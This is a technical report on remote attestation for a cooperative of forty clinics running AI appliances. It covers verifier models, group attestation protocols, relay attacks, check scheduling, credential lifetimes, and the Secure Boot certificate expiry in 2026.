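2. The verifiers return signed verdicts, which the appliance stores.
3. When clinic 9 connects, clinic 23's appliance presents the stored verdicts.
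4. Clinic 9 checks the signatures and the age of the verdicts, then applies its own policy.

In the background-check model, clinic 9 asks at the moment it needs to know:

1. Clinic 9 connects and asks clinic 23's appliance for evidence.
2. Clinic 9 forwards that evidence to the verifier without interpreting it.
3. The verifier sends its verdict to clinic 9, which decides whether to continue.

The passport model suits appliances with poor connections. A rural clinic can fetch its verdict whenever the line is working, and clinic 9 can check the signatures without contacting a verifier. The stored verdict is small, whereas evidence with a full boot log can take up megabytes. The passport model still fails if the verifier is unreachable when the stored verdict expires.

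A verdict issued at eight in the morning does not cover tampering at nine. The clinics could use passports for questions about public guidelines, and run background checks before sending patient data to a protected server. Birkholz and colleagues also describe a combination in which, after a background check, the relying party returns the verdict to the appliance, which can then show it to others.

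The passport and background-check models need different standards. In the passport model, every clinic's appliance must be able to process the verdicts, but only the verifiers have to process evidence from different makers' hardware. The background-check model also needs a standard way to carry that evidence through the relying party.

### Which companies stand behind a hardware report

Even verifiers that members run themselves may depend on an outside service. Spina and colleagues sort hardware evidence into three types according to whom the relying party has to trust:

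| Type | What the verifier checks | Whom it has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| A, silicon-rooted | A certificate chain that ends at the chip maker's public root | The chip maker's certificates |
| B, provider-mediated | A credential or signed verdict from a cloud provider | The chip maker's certificates and the cloud provider |
| C, vendor-service-mediated | A signed verdict from a service that the hardware maker runs | The hardware maker, both for its chips and for its service |

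One machine can provide more than one type of evidence. A protected server might offer Type A evidence for its processor and Type C evidence for its GPU. Apple's weekly certificate for a Mac also seems to fit Type C, because Apple's servers have to issue it. The cooperative would encounter Type B evidence if it rented a cloud server during a busy period.

If all five member verifiers use the same company's service to check every GPU, the three-of-five rule doesn't protect that part of the verdict. A wrong answer from the service would mislead all five, and an outage would stop them all. With Type A evidence, each verifier can check the signatures itself, although it still needs current information about revoked certificates. In either case, the chip maker keeps some power over admission because it issues the certificates.

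Spina and colleagues leave each relying party to choose which types it accepts, and they don't rank them. They expect people who never chose the provider, such as a service's end users, to insist on Type A. A relying party can also accept Type A in general plus one named Type C service for one component. That policy seems sensible for the protected servers, provided each report states its type.

### Checking a whole group at once

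Researchers have spent more than a decade on protocols in which devices help to check one another. The first was SEDA, which Asokan, Brasser and colleagues, in *SEDA*, presented in 2015 for large groups of small devices such as factory sensors. It works like this:

1. When a device joins, it agrees on a secret key with each neighbour. The neighbours also learn which software hash to expect from each other.
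2. The verifier sends a nonce to one device, the initiator. The request spreads from neighbour to neighbour and forms a tree.
3. Each device sends its measurement to its parent in the tree, with a check value that depends on their shared key.
4. The parent compares the measurement with the expected hash. It then adds up how many devices below it took part and how many passed.
5. The initiator signs the totals and its own measurement. The verifier accepts the group only if every device took part and passed.

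Suppose the forty clinics arrange their appliances this way. The initiator has three neighbours, each of which heads a group of thirteen, including itself, for a total of 1 + 3 × 13 = 40 machines. Each head reports that twelve out of twelve machines below it passed. The initiator adds the three heads to get 39 out of 39, and the verifier checks one signature instead of forty.

Asokan and colleagues calculated SEDA's resource use on two small processor designs and simulated networks of 10 to 1,000,000 devices. The running time grew with the logarithm of the network's size in a tree, but in proportion to the size in a long chain. The initiator was the bottleneck on the slower processor, where a single digital signature would take an estimated 57 seconds.

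SEDA checks devices at different times, so malware can evade detection by moving between them. Suppose appliance A passes at 10:00 while malware is running on appliance B. The malware copies itself to A and erases itself from B, and B passes at 10:05. Both appliances have passed, even though they were never both clean at the same time.

*TOCTOU Resilient Attestation for IoT Networks (Full Version)* (Frolikov, Prapty and Kim, 2025) describes TRAIN, a protocol that has all the devices in a network measure themselves at the same time. The verifier's request sets a time late enough for every device to receive the request first. Devices without a clock work out how long to wait from their depth in the network tree. In one calculated example, a chain of 10,000 devices with a delay of one millisecond per step would spread its measurements over 10 seconds without TRAIN, but over about a millisecond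 with it if the delays were equal.

TRAIN is also fast because its devices don't hash their whole memory. In one version, protected hardware records when the program memory last changed, and the device signs only that short record. This requires changes to the processor, which the researchers made on a programmable chip, but the clinics can't buy an AI appliance that has them.

*ESAU* (Hsu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests its scheme on the closest match to the clinics' hardware, a Raspberry Pi 4 (a small, cheap computer) with a discrete TPM. Each device seals a secret to its approved register values, so a device with altered software can't compute the key for its next session with its owner. TPM operations take up nearly all the running time.

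| Protocol | Time per device | Largest simulated network | Simulated time for the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEDA, Asokan and colleagues | 0.86 seconds at 8 MHz or 0.014 at 24 MHz, with four neighbours | 1,000,000 | Logarithmic growth in trees |
| TRAIN, Frolikov and colleagues | 0.043 seconds at 8 MHz | 1,000,000 | 0.34 seconds if every device connects directly to the verifier; logarithmic growth in trees |
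| ESAU, Hsu and colleagues | 0.53 seconds | 100,000 | 1.7 to 3.2 seconds in trees |

The ESAU figures are hard to reconcile. The 3.2 seconds is for a binary tree, which would need 17 layers to hold 100,000 devices, yet Hsu and colleagues also report 5.3 seconds for a single path through only five layers. The time for one device is probably the safer figure to plan with.

### Why group protocols fail when owners can open the machines

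SEDA and TRAIN exclude physical attacks, and Hsu and colleagues assume that nobody can compromise the TPM. In the clinic network, an owner may have the time and tools to extract keys.

Aggregation makes this worse, because an owner who opens one appliance can fake the results for a whole group. Suppose clinic 23 heads one of the three groups of thirteen, and its owner extracts the keys that its appliance shares with its neighbours. The owner can then forge clinic 23's own measurement and report that all twelve appliances below it passed, without contacting any of them.

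*On the Design and Security of Collective Remote Attestation Protocols* (Ahmadi, Le-Papin and colleagues, 2024) reviews forty protocols for attesting groups of devices. In one of them, SIMPLE+, every device holds the same two keys, so anyone who extracts them from one device can impersonate the entire network. Another protocol, SANA, gives each device its own signing key, so an attacker who extracts one device's key can forge evidence only for that device.

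Some protocols try to detect physical attacks by assuming that an attacker has to take a device offline for a while. The devices exchange frequent signals and treat a long silence as a sign of tampering. But a clinic's appliance can also go offline because of a power cut or building work. TEE.fail extracted an Intel key in about 15 minutes, and an owner could easily pass off an outage of that length as a restart. Ahmadi and colleagues note that few of these protocols consider attackers who read secrets without taking the device offline.

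Neighbours can also make false accusations. In SADAN, another protocol in the review, a device can accuse a neighbour, and a jury of other devices then checks the accused. If the jury finds the accused healthy, it accuses the accuser, which must pass a check in the next round. A cooperative could copy this rule to discourage members from using attestation in personal disputes.

Trees also depend on a stable network. According to *PADS* (2018), SEDA requires all devices to stay connected throughout the check. *Remote Attestation* (2021) notes that trees tolerate faults poorly and that rebuilding them when devices come and go adds a lot of overhead. The results may also be too coarse. *ERASMUS* (2017) explains that group protocols can report anything from one yes or no for the whole network to the state of every device. The clinics need a result for each device so they know which one to stop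 using. SEDA can list the devices that fail, but this makes its messages longer.

SEDA can save time in very large networks by checking a random sample. With more than 100,000 devices, a sample of about 9 per cent is enough to estimate the share of healthy devices to within one percentage point, at 95 per cent confidence. But if one of forty appliances is unhealthy, a random sample of ten would miss it 75 per cent of the time.

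The clinics' forty appliances don't need any of this machinery, because a verifier could check them directly, one after another, in about 21 seconds at the speed Hsu and colleagues measured. The clinics should probably borrow only TRAIN's idea of having every device attest at the same moment, by having the verifier send all forty challenges at once.

### When a verifier lies or stays silent

Spina and colleagues separate the program that produces a verdict from the "publisher" that sends it out. An attacker who controls the publisher could hide a failure, resend an old pass or alter a verdict.

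The main defence is a signed event number. Each verdict carries the machine's name, the result, the time and a number that rises by one with each event, and a signature covers all four. Suppose event 411 for clinic 23 is a pass and event 412 is a failure. If the publisher hides event 412 and sends event 411 again, clinic 9 rejects it because it has already seen that number. If event 413 arrives next, clinic 9 can see the gap and ask for the missing verdict.

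If the publisher sends nothing, clinic 9 stops trusting clinic 23 after a set time. A restart begins a new series of numbers, so clinic 9 must discard its earlier trust and wait for a complete new check. Otherwise an attacker could force a restart and reuse low numbers.

Numbering the verdicts doesn't help if the attacker also has the key that signs them. The attacker could then show clinic 4 a signed failure for event 412 and clinic 9 a signed pass, and neither clinic would see a gap in the series. To expose this, Spina and colleagues record every verdict in a public append-only log. Anyone can add entries to the log, but nobody can remove them unnoticed. The simplest such log works like a TPM register, so changing or deleting event 412 would change every later value.

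Clinic 9 compares the verdict it received with the one in the log. If the two differ, the clinic has two signed statements that contradict each other.

Spina and colleagues' claim that this proves the lie "publicly and irrefutably" seems too strong. The publisher could also leave a failure out of the log, so the program that produces the verdict should write the entry itself. The log's operator could also show different versions to different clinics, and the clinics would notice only if they compared their latest log values.

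A log also can't expose a verifier that gives everyone the same wrong answer. If a dishonest operator approves clinic 23's altered appliance and records a pass, the log will still be consistent. The cooperative could require each entry to include a hash of the evidence and have the verifiers keep the evidence for a few months. Another verifier could then repeat the check and prove the first verdict wrong.

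ESAU uses another method to reduce the need to trust the verifier. The device's owner and the cloud verifier each supply a nonce, and the verifier never sees the owner's. The TPM hashes the measurement with the owner's nonce, then includes the result in its response to the verifier. The verifier can check the response but can't substitute another measurement, because it can't compute the matching hash. The owner can therefore detect whether the verifier has changed a report, but can't force it to reply.

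### When a good machine covers for a bad one

Suppose the owner of clinic 23 has two servers. Server A is healthy, while server B copies every query to a hidden file. Clinic 9 connects to server B, and the owner carries out a relay attack:

1. Clinic 9 sends a fresh nonce to server B.
2. Server B forwards the nonce to server A.
3. Server A's hardware signs an honest report that contains the nonce.
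4. Server B returns this report, and clinic 9 sends its query to server B.

The signature is genuine and the nonce is fresh, so neither check reveals the attack. Clinic 9 has learned that a healthy server exists but hasn't confirmed that it is connected to that server.

To prevent this, the report has to include a hash of the connection's public key, as the paired processor and GPU reports do. Server A's software puts the hash of its own key into the report. Clinic 9 compares it with the key its connection uses, finds server B's key instead and disconnects. Server B can't use server A's key because it doesn't have the private half. Spina and colleagues point out that the public key is enough, because only the holder of the private key can complete the connection and derive the temporary keys that encrypt the data.

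A passport needs the same protection. If the stored verdict names only clinic 23, any machine with a copy can present it as its own, so the verifiers should include the hash of the appliance's connection key in the verdict.

This protection is weaker on an ordinary appliance because its owner has administrator rights. The owner could use machine A's TPM to sign a report that contains machine B's key. Requiring a key that the TPM generated and holds, like the one from enrolment, prevents this substitution. But the owner could still use machine A's TPM to complete the connection on machine B's behalf. On a protected server, the TEE keeps the key and the reporting software out of the owner's reach, unless the owner opens the machine and extracts the hardware's signing key.

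The clinics' network equipment can also break the link. Many organisations have a security gateway that decrypts traffic, inspects it and encrypts it again. Clinic 9's appliance would receive the gateway's key instead of clinic 23's, and the comparison would fail. The clinics can exempt this traffic from decryption, or set up a second encrypted channel inside the first and bind the report to that one.

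Some encrypted connections let a returning visitor send data before the new handshake finishes. An attacker can replay such data, possibly to a different server, so Spina and colleagues require attested servers to refuse it or turn the feature off. They also warn that researchers have found relay attacks against some designs that put the report inside the handshake. Sending the report just after the handshake, and before any patient data, avoids that weakness.

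### What the reports reveal about members

Evidence has to be detailed to be useful, and the details can help an attacker. A report that lists clinic 23's firmware version also shows which known flaws an attacker could exploit there. Birkholz and colleagues warn that evidence about applications can reveal facts about the people who use them. For example, if a clinic's local software list includes a program for managing addiction treatment, that suggests some of its patients are being treated for addiction.

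The pattern of checks also reveals clinics' activity. With background checks, the verifier learns each time clinic 9 prepares to send clinic 23 a query. Restart times can show when a clinic closes or has technical trouble. Passports hide most of this traffic because the verifier sees only that clinic 23 renewed its verdict.

The cooperative can limit what each party sees. Members need only the verdict, the approved release number, the expiry time and the connection key. The five verifiers need the platform measurements, but a clinic can check its own local files and keep the list of those files private. An appliance should confirm a verifier's identity before sending it any evidence.

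Spina and colleagues go further and put the program that judges the evidence inside the protected machine, or in a neighbouring protected area. Raw evidence stays inside, and other parties receive only a signed verdict. This works well against a curious cloud provider. At clinic 23, however, an owner who had extracted the hardware's keys could forge the verdict, and nobody outside could check it against the raw evidence. The clinics should probably accept less privacy and send platform evidence to the member verifiers.

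A public log creates a similar conflict, because it could reveal publicly that clinic 23 failed a check on Tuesday. The cooperative could share the entries only with its members and publish just the latest log value each day. Outsiders would learn nothing about individual clinics, but nobody could alter past entries without producing a different value.

Direct Anonymous Attestation hides even the machine's identity. According to Birkholz and colleagues, the verifier can confirm only that the machine belongs to a large set. This suits a maker with millions of devices better than forty clinics that know one another, where clinic 9 wants to know whose server will read its patients' data. The method could still be useful for a member survey or a shared fault report, where the cooperative needs to know that a genuine appliance sent the message but not which one.

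## Setting the refresh cycles

At nine in the morning, a verifier sends clinic 23's appliance a nonce and receives a valid quote a second later. The nonce proves only that the TPM signed the quote after nine. If the appliance last restarted three weeks ago, the quote's measurements of the firmware, bootloaders and kernel are three weeks old. *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Certificate Management Protocols* (Tschofenig, Brockhaus et al., 2026) gives the example of a bootloader's measurement, which normally changes when somebody updates the bootloader, not when a new nonce arrives.

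Asking for quotes more often therefore achieves little unless the appliance also measures itself more often. What that takes depends on the layer:

| Evidence | When the appliance measures it | How to get a newer measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware, bootloaders, kernel | When the machine starts | Restart the machine |
| Initial contents of a protected virtual machine | When the virtual machine starts | Restart the virtual machine |
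| Model, system prompt, filter rules | When the AI server loads them | Reload the files |
| Programs that Linux runs | As each one loads | Nothing needed, as new entries appear by themselves |
| Kernel tables, processes, connections | Whenever the monitoring program runs | Run it again |

Only a restart renews the boot measurements. The cooperative should probably restart each appliance once a week, at night, which takes a few minutes and clears malware that exists only in memory. A TPM 2.0 quote includes a count of restarts, so the verifier can confirm that the restart happened.

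Some malware stops a machine from restarting, so that its owner can't install updates and has to pay a ransom. As a defence, Birkholz and colleagues describe a watchdog timer in protected hardware that forces a restart unless it regularly receives fresh attestation results. In a clinic, the timer would have to allow for several days without internet, or it would keep restarting a healthy appliance during an outage.

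### Nonces, timestamps and epoch identifiers

A verifier can date evidence in three ways. The simplest is a timestamp, which the appliance signs along with its measurements. The verifier compares the timestamp with its own clock and allows for some difference between the two devices' clocks. If it accepts evidence up to five minutes old and the clocks may differ by 30 seconds, it accepts timestamps up to five and a half minutes behind its own clock. The appliance can send evidence without waiting for a request, so this method suits a poor connection.

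But timestamps need a clock that the owner can't change. Birkholz and colleagues note that many TEEs have no clock inside the protected area. At clinic 23, the owner could set the outside clock to tomorrow morning, collect evidence with tomorrow's date, and then tamper with the machine tonight. The evidence would look fresh in the morning even though it was collected before the tampering.

With a nonce, the appliance doesn't need a clock, because its signature must have been made after the verifier sent the nonce. However, the appliance has to be online for each check, each check takes an extra exchange of messages, and the verifier has to store every nonce until the answer arrives. The verifier should also reject late answers. In Tschofenig and colleagues' draft, the issuer of a nonce can specify how many seconds it stays valid. With a limit of ten minutes, an appliance could sign at once,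 be compromised a minute later and still submit the clean report.

Epoch identifiers work like a shared nonce. A distributor sends a new value to all the appliances and verifiers, say every five minutes, and each appliance puts the latest value in its evidence. Only the distributor needs a clock. Because messages take time to arrive, a verifier usually accepts the previous value as well as the current one, so evidence can be almost ten minutes old.

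The distributor also gives attackers a new target. Birkholz and colleagues warn that an attacker who can change the identifiers could keep the whole network in one epoch forever, so that old evidence never expires. Signing and numbering the broadcasts lets recipients detect any that are altered, missing or reordered, but not those that are late. A compromised router could therefore delay broadcasts to the verifier, causing the verifier to accept evidence from before a break-in.

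Nonces are the best choice for forty appliances because the verifiers can easily keep track of forty numbers. Epoch identifiers would become worthwhile in a network of many thousands.

### The chance of catching an intruder

Say an intruder controls an appliance for a time *d*, and a check during that time would reveal it. The verifier checks at regular intervals of length *T*. If the intrusion starts at a random moment, then

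chance of catching it = min(1, *d*/*T*)

If the verifier checks every hour, it catches a ten-minute intrusion only if a check falls within those ten minutes. For an intrusion that starts at a random time, the chance is 10/60, or 17 per cent. To raise that chance to 90 per cent, the verifier would have to check every 11 minutes.

Detection depends on how long the intruder's trace lasts, which can be much longer than the intruder's stay. When Linux measures a program into the TPM, the entry remains until the next restart. A malicious program that runs for ten minutes and deletes itself will therefore still show up at the next hourly check. The intruder could restart the machine to clear the register, but that raises the restart count. The 17 per cent figure applies to an intruder who takes over a program that is already running and never loads a new file.

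The formula also holds only if the intruder doesn't know the schedule. An intruder who knows that checks run on the hour can arrive at 10:01, leave at 10:59, and repeat this all day without being present for a check.

Random timing takes this advantage away. The verifier can draw each gap from an exponential distribution with mean *T*, which makes a check equally likely at every moment, no matter how long ago the last one was. Having just seen a check tells the intruder nothing about the next. The chance becomes

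chance of catching it = 1 − e^(−*d*/*T*)

| Length of intrusion | Hourly checks, schedule unknown | Hourly checks, schedule known | Random checks, one an hour on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1.7% | 0% | 1.7% |
| 10 minutes | 17% | 0% | 15% |
| 30 minutes | 50% | 0% | 39% |
| 55 minutes | 92% | 0% | 60% |
| 2 hours | 100% | 100% | 86% |

Randomly timed checks are slightly worse than evenly spaced ones at catching an intruder who doesn't know the schedule, because some bunch together and leave long gaps. They are far better at catching a clinic owner, who can watch the checks for months before tampering and would learn a regular schedule. The owner's risk also grows with each attempt, so tampering for ten minutes on each of ten days carries an 81 per cent chance of being caught at least once.

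The cooperative can use both scheduled and random checks. A scheduled check every 15 minutes limits the age of the evidence, and random checks, also averaging one every 15 minutes, can catch intruders who work around the schedule. A ten-minute intrusion that avoids every scheduled check still has a 49 per cent chance of coinciding with a random one.

### Appliances that measure themselves

All this assumes that the verifier can reach the appliance at any time. In *ERASMUS*, a design for small unattended devices, the device measures its own memory on a schedule. It stores each result with the time and a check value made with a key that only protected code can use. The verifier collects the stored results later.

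The time between measurements determines whether a short intrusion leaves a record, and the time between collections determines how soon the verifier learns of it. A device that measures every five minutes and reports once a day will record any ten-minute intrusion, but the verifier may not find out until almost a day later. Malware can delete the record, but it can't forge a clean one without the key, so the verifier can detect the deletion from the missing record.

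The device needs a clock that software can't change. Without one, malware could stay through a measurement, delete the result, set the clock back and leave. The device would then take a clean measurement for the same time slot. ERASMUS can also vary the gaps between measurements, using a random number generator seeded with the secret key, while keeping each gap between a lower and an upper limit. The lower limit should be close to zero, because malware that detects a measurement can run for at least that long before the next one.

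On a 1 GHz development board, measuring 10 megabytes of memory took 0.29 seconds, while returning stored results took about 0.015 milliseconds. At the same speed, an AI appliance with 128 gigabytes would need about an hour to measure all its memory. Even at 2 gigabytes a second, it would need 64 seconds. A runtime monitor that runs every minute can therefore inspect only selected parts of memory, such as the kernel's tables.

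Measuring more often doesn't completely solve the problem. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (2020) points out that separate measurements always leave gaps in which malware can enter and leave. In its toy example, a device would have to spend almost 80 per cent of its processor time on measuring to catch all such malware.

Malware can also evade a measurement in progress by copying itself from memory that the device hasn't measured yet to memory that it has. *SMARM+* (2026) builds on an earlier scheme that measures the blocks of memory in a secret random order, so the malware doesn't know which blocks are safe. In a simple model, the malware occupies one of *n* blocks and jumps to a random block after each block measurement. It escapes a full pass with probability (1 − 1/*n*)^*n*, or about 37 per cent when *n* is large. The probability that it escapes five passes is below 1 per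 cent.

Self-measurement would mostly help rural clinics with unreliable connections. But an ordinary appliance has no protected place to run the measuring code, and its owner could replace it. The stored results would therefore be good evidence of whether an outside intruder had tampered with the appliance, but weak evidence of whether the owner had.

### How long a credential should last

An appliance that passes its checks needs some way to prove it to other clinics. The verifiers could issue a credential, a short-lived certificate that clinic 9 demands before it sends a query. If the verifiers accept evidence up to *T* old, the credential lasts for *L*, and nobody can cancel it, the worst case with *T* = 15 minutes and *L* = 60 minutes looks like this:

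1. At 9:00, clinic 23's appliance produces clean evidence. An intruder takes it over a moment later.
2. At 9:15, the verifiers issue a credential based on that evidence, which is only just recent enough.
3. At 10:15, the credential expires.

Other clinics may therefore keep trusting the appliance for up to *T* + *L* = 75 minutes after the break-in. Checking every minute would reduce this only to 61 minutes, whereas cutting the credential's life to 15 minutes would reduce it to 30. A group that wants to limit the damage should usually shorten the credential's life first.

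Spina and colleagues recommend that such credentials last no more than two to three times the attestation interval. For a 15-minute interval that means 30 to 45 minutes, so the 60-minute credential in the example lasts too long. A 30-minute credential cuts the worst case to 45 minutes.

They also want a failed check to cancel everything the machine still holds, whatever its expiry date. That helps only if notice of the cancellation arrives, so an attacker who can cut clinic 9 off from the verifiers still has the full *T* + *L*.

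Connections can outlast credentials too. If clinic 9 opens a connection at 10:14 and leaves it open all day, it keeps sending queries to a machine whose credential expired at 10:15. Clinic 9's appliance should close the connection when the credential expires and shouldn't resume it without a new check. Spina and colleagues suggest that the tickets used to resume connections last no longer than one attestation interval.

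Very short credentials have a cost. If they last three minutes, a four-minute failure of the verifiers stops all queries between clinics.

### When an appliance goes silent

Spina and colleagues set a default interval of 60 seconds for runtime evidence. If a machine sends nothing for two intervals, their framework counts it as failed. Without this rule, an intruder could hide a bad result by cutting the connection.

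The two-minute limit suits a data centre better than a clinic on an ordinary broadband line. If each of the forty appliances had one ten-minute outage a week, the network would expel about six healthy appliances a day. Spina and colleagues also recommend rebuilding a failed machine from scratch instead of repairing it. If each rebuild took an hour, a technician would spend most of the day reinstalling healthy machines.

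A longer interval would keep appliances from losing their standing during short outages. With a check every 15 minutes, an appliance loses its standing after 30 minutes without a report, so it keeps its standing through a ten-minute outage if it reports as soon as its line returns. However, an appliance that falls silent because somebody is tampering with it also keeps its standing for up to half an hour.

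It is probably better to treat silence differently from bad evidence, which is a failure. When an appliance goes silent, its state is unknown, so the other clinics stop sending it queries until it passes a complete new check, and nobody has to reinstall anything. At ten minutes a week, each appliance would be out of action for 0.1 per cent of the time.

The protected servers need an extra rule, since somebody with physical access could extract a signing key during a short outage. If a server was silent for ten minutes but its restart count didn't change, a line fault probably caused the silence. If the count went up and the clinic can't explain the restart, two witnesses should inspect the seals before the server receives patient data again.

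The verifiers should also rule out faults of their own. If a verifier loses its connection for three minutes, all forty appliances will appear to stop responding at once.

### What frequent checks cost

In a network of 10,000 appliances that each report every 60 seconds, the verifier must check about 167 reports a second. If each report takes 20 milliseconds of processor time, this would keep three or four processor cores busy. The appliances should spread their reports over the minute, because sending them all at once would overload the verifier and then leave it idle.

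Forty appliances that each attest once a minute produce only two reports every three seconds. At Hsu and colleagues' figure of 0.53 seconds per attestation, each TPM would probably be busy for less than 1 per cent of the time.

Data volume could be a bigger problem. If each report included a 2-megabyte log, forty appliances would send 115 gigabytes a day to each verifier. An appliance should send only the entries it has added since the last check. The verifier can then continue its calculation from the last register value it accepted.

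People's time to investigate false alarms will probably limit the refresh rate before processor time does. A 60-second interval means 57,600 checks a day, so even one false alarm in 10,000 checks would produce about six to investigate every day.

### Leases and offline operation

Microsoft recommends treating access to keys, models and data as a "renewable lease" that expires unless the machine keeps producing evidence that matches the approved state. The usual way to withdraw access is to send a cancellation, which does nothing if it doesn't arrive. With a lease, a lost message interrupts a healthy appliance's access for a while but never leaves a bad one with access indefinitely.

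Disconnected machines are the hard case. Microsoft notes that they can't rely on live updates or revocation, so they have to check and enforce the rules locally, and should put off risky operations until somebody can check the machine again. For a clinic whose line is down for two days, the length of the lease could depend on what it covers:

- Queries from other clinics stop when the credential expires, within the hour.
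- The key for an overnight job, such as summarising discharge letters, lasts as long as the job should take.
- The shared index of guidelines stays usable for a week, with a visible warning about its age after the first day.
- The clinic's own patient records have no lease. Locking doctors out because of a broken cable could hurt somebody, and the records belong to the clinic anyway.

The appliance must enforce its lease while offline, but it can't rely on the system clock because the owner can change it. A TPM has its own clock, which software can move forward but not back, and it can block the use of a key once that clock passes a set value. Moving the clock forward only ends the lease sooner. However, the TPM's clock stops when the power is off, so a one-week lease lasts for a week of running time.

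Ending a lease also can't recover anything the appliance has already released, such as a disk key the owner has copied. When a lease ends because of a failed check, the cooperative has to change every shared key the appliance held.

### Eight clocks

Runtime checks and credentials have the shortest refresh cycles. Other cycles last months or years, and people tend to forget them. The periods below are proposals for the forty clinics. Only the 60-second interval and the limit on credentials follow Spina and colleagues' recommendations.

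| Clock | Proposed period | Reason | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime evidence | 60 seconds on protected servers; 15 minutes plus random checks on ordinary appliances | Limits how long an intruder goes unnoticed | No evidence for two intervals |
| Credentials | 3 minutes on protected servers; 30 minutes on ordinary appliances | Limits what a compromised appliance can do before it loses access | An appliance that failed a check still receives queries |
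| Vendor revocation data | Download daily; stop using it after its own expiry date | Makers withdraw leaked keys and flawed firmware | Two verifiers disagree about the same quote |
| Minimum firmware version | Review weekly; enforce a fix within two weeks, or two days if serious | Attackers know about flaws that have a published fix | An appliance passes with a version that has a known hole |
| Boot certificates | Check every three months; start replacing two years before expiry | Firmware gives no warning | Updates to the bootloader or deny list stop installing |
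| Device keys | New certificate from the cooperative every year, and new keys after a broken seal | Limits the use of a copied key | One identity appears on two machines |
| Signature algorithms | Review yearly | Replacement can take years | A verifier accepts an algorithm that the cooperative has banned |
| Hardware retirement | When the maker's firmware support ends | Nobody will fix new flaws | A published flaw has no fix for that model |

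The cooperative should stagger the yearly and longer refresh cycles across the clinics. If all forty device certificates expire on the same day, one mistake in the renewal script shuts down the whole network. If the expiration dates are spread over the year, three or four certificates expire each month, and the cooperative notices the mistake while at least 36 appliances still work.

### The Secure Boot certificates that expired in 2026

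The boot certificate clock ran out for most of the world's PCs in 2026. Since 2012 nearly every PC has carried the same few secure boot certificates from Microsoft, issued in 2011. Microsoft (2025) lists the expiry dates and replacements:

| 2011 certificate | Expired | What it signs | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Corporation KEK CA | 24 June 2026 | Changes to the allow and deny lists | One 2023 certificate |
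| Microsoft UEFI CA | 27 June 2026 | Bootloaders for other systems, and firmware on plug-in cards | Two 2023 certificates, one for each use |
| Microsoft Windows Production PCA | 19 October 2026 | The Windows bootloader | One 2023 certificate |

Most Linux appliances depend on these certificates too, because Microsoft signs their first bootloader, shim.

Nothing visible happened on 24 June. *Microsoft UEFI CA rotation*, a notice from Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu Linux, explains that firmware ignores the expiry date when it checks a signature, so old bootloaders still start. An appliance with only the 2011 certificates boots normally and can pass attestation.

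The machine loses protection against new attacks. According to Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026), it can no longer receive fixes for the early stages of booting or new entries for the deny list. If researchers find another flaw like the one BlackLotus exploited, Microsoft can't block the vulnerable bootloader on that machine by adding it to the list. Canonical adds that without updates to shim, an attacker may be able to replace later boot components with old, vulnerable versions.

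Canonical warns that Ubuntu updates may require the 2023 certificates starting in the last quarter of 2026, and that a machine without them may become unable to install any updates or new programs. This applies to the clinics if they buy NVIDIA's DGX Spark, whose operating system is based on Ubuntu.

Microsoft began replacing the certificates in 2024, but Windows Latest's *Microsoft* (2026) reports that a meaningful number of PCs still hadn't received the new ones when the June deadline passed. In a forum answer, Microsoft called the dates "hard deadlines" but said that the new certificates could still be installed afterwards by the same procedure. Even a machine that has been offline for months will get them when it reconnects, according to Windows Latest's *Windows 11 Secure Boot certificates have expired* (2026).

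Linux machines usually get the certificates through fwupd, a firmware update tool. fwupd's *UEFI Secure Boot Certificates* describes two obstacles. The firmware may have too little storage space left, and the computer's maker has to sign the new certificate that controls the lists, so the owner may have to wait indefinitely if the maker no longer supports the machine. fwupd has delivered more than ten million deny-list updates with a success rate above 99 per cent. If certificate updates failed 1 per cent of the time, the chance of at least one failure among the forty appliances would be 33 per cent.

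Adding a certificate also changes register 7, so a verifier that has only the old value will reject the appliance, and a disk key sealed to that register will stay locked. fwupd warns that owners may need their disk recovery code. Canonical paused its rollout because of problems on machines that run both Windows and Linux with TPM-based disk encryption, and completed it on 23 June, the day before the first certificate expired.

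A clinic that finds an appliance with only the 2011 certificates could proceed as follows:

1. Ask the maker whether it has signed the new certificate for that model.
2. Install the updates on a spare machine first, so that the cooperative can publish the new reference values.
3. Check that the clinic's paper recovery key works.
4. Install the updates, reseal the disk key and restart. On Ubuntu there are four separate updates, so the verifier may briefly see an appliance with only some of them.
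5. Leave the 2011 certificates in place. Microsoft also used them to sign firmware on plug-in cards, possibly including the graphics card, and Red Hat says hardware makers have no plans to revoke them soon.

The verifier should then require the 2023 certificates, because an appliance without them looks healthy in every other way. For members with Windows machines, the next deadline is in 2027. Windows Forum's *Windows Update Certificate Expiry in 2027* (2026) reports that PCs without certain security updates by 17 May or 19 June that year may lose access to Windows Update.

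### Why the firmware clock has to run faster

AI is probably giving clinics less time to install fixes. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic restricted access to its model Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in its hacking ability. Such a model could help attackers find new flaws and exploit known ones.

Known flaws are probably the more urgent worry for the clinics. When a manufacturer publishes a firmware update, anyone can compare the old and new versions to see what changed. An attacker then has to turn the flaw into a working attack. If an AI model can do this in hours, a clinic that waits three months to install the update is exposed for nearly all of that time.

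The minimum firmware version deals with this kind of flaw if the cooperative raises it promptly. Two weeks is a reasonable limit for ordinary fixes, but two days is better for a flaw that lets an administrator defeat a TEE, because every clinic owner is an administrator. As with software releases, some machines will miss the short deadline and drop out. The cooperative should accept that for the six protected servers, but could allow more time for an appliance that serves only its own clinic.

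### Replacing signature algorithms

Every quote, certificate and verdict depends on a signature algorithm, and the common ones will eventually stop being secure. RSA is secure only while nobody can factor the large number in the public key into its two primes. Researchers factored an 829-bit number in 2020, and new records followed in 2026, so 1,024-bit keys no longer have a comfortable safety margin.

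TPM 2.0 chips normally use 2,048-bit RSA or elliptic-curve keys, so these records don't threaten them directly. By standard estimates, breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key takes about four billion (2³²) times as much work as breaking a 1,024-bit one. But the cooperative should search now for 1,024-bit keys in older equipment, such as network devices and door-card systems, and have the verifiers reject them. A new record could be set at any time, so the cooperative also needs a way to act between its yearly reviews.

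Quantum computers are a separate threat. A large enough one would break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography at any practical key size, and nobody knows when one will exist. Spina and colleagues sort the algorithms by who can change them, which is also a sensible order for the clinics to work in.

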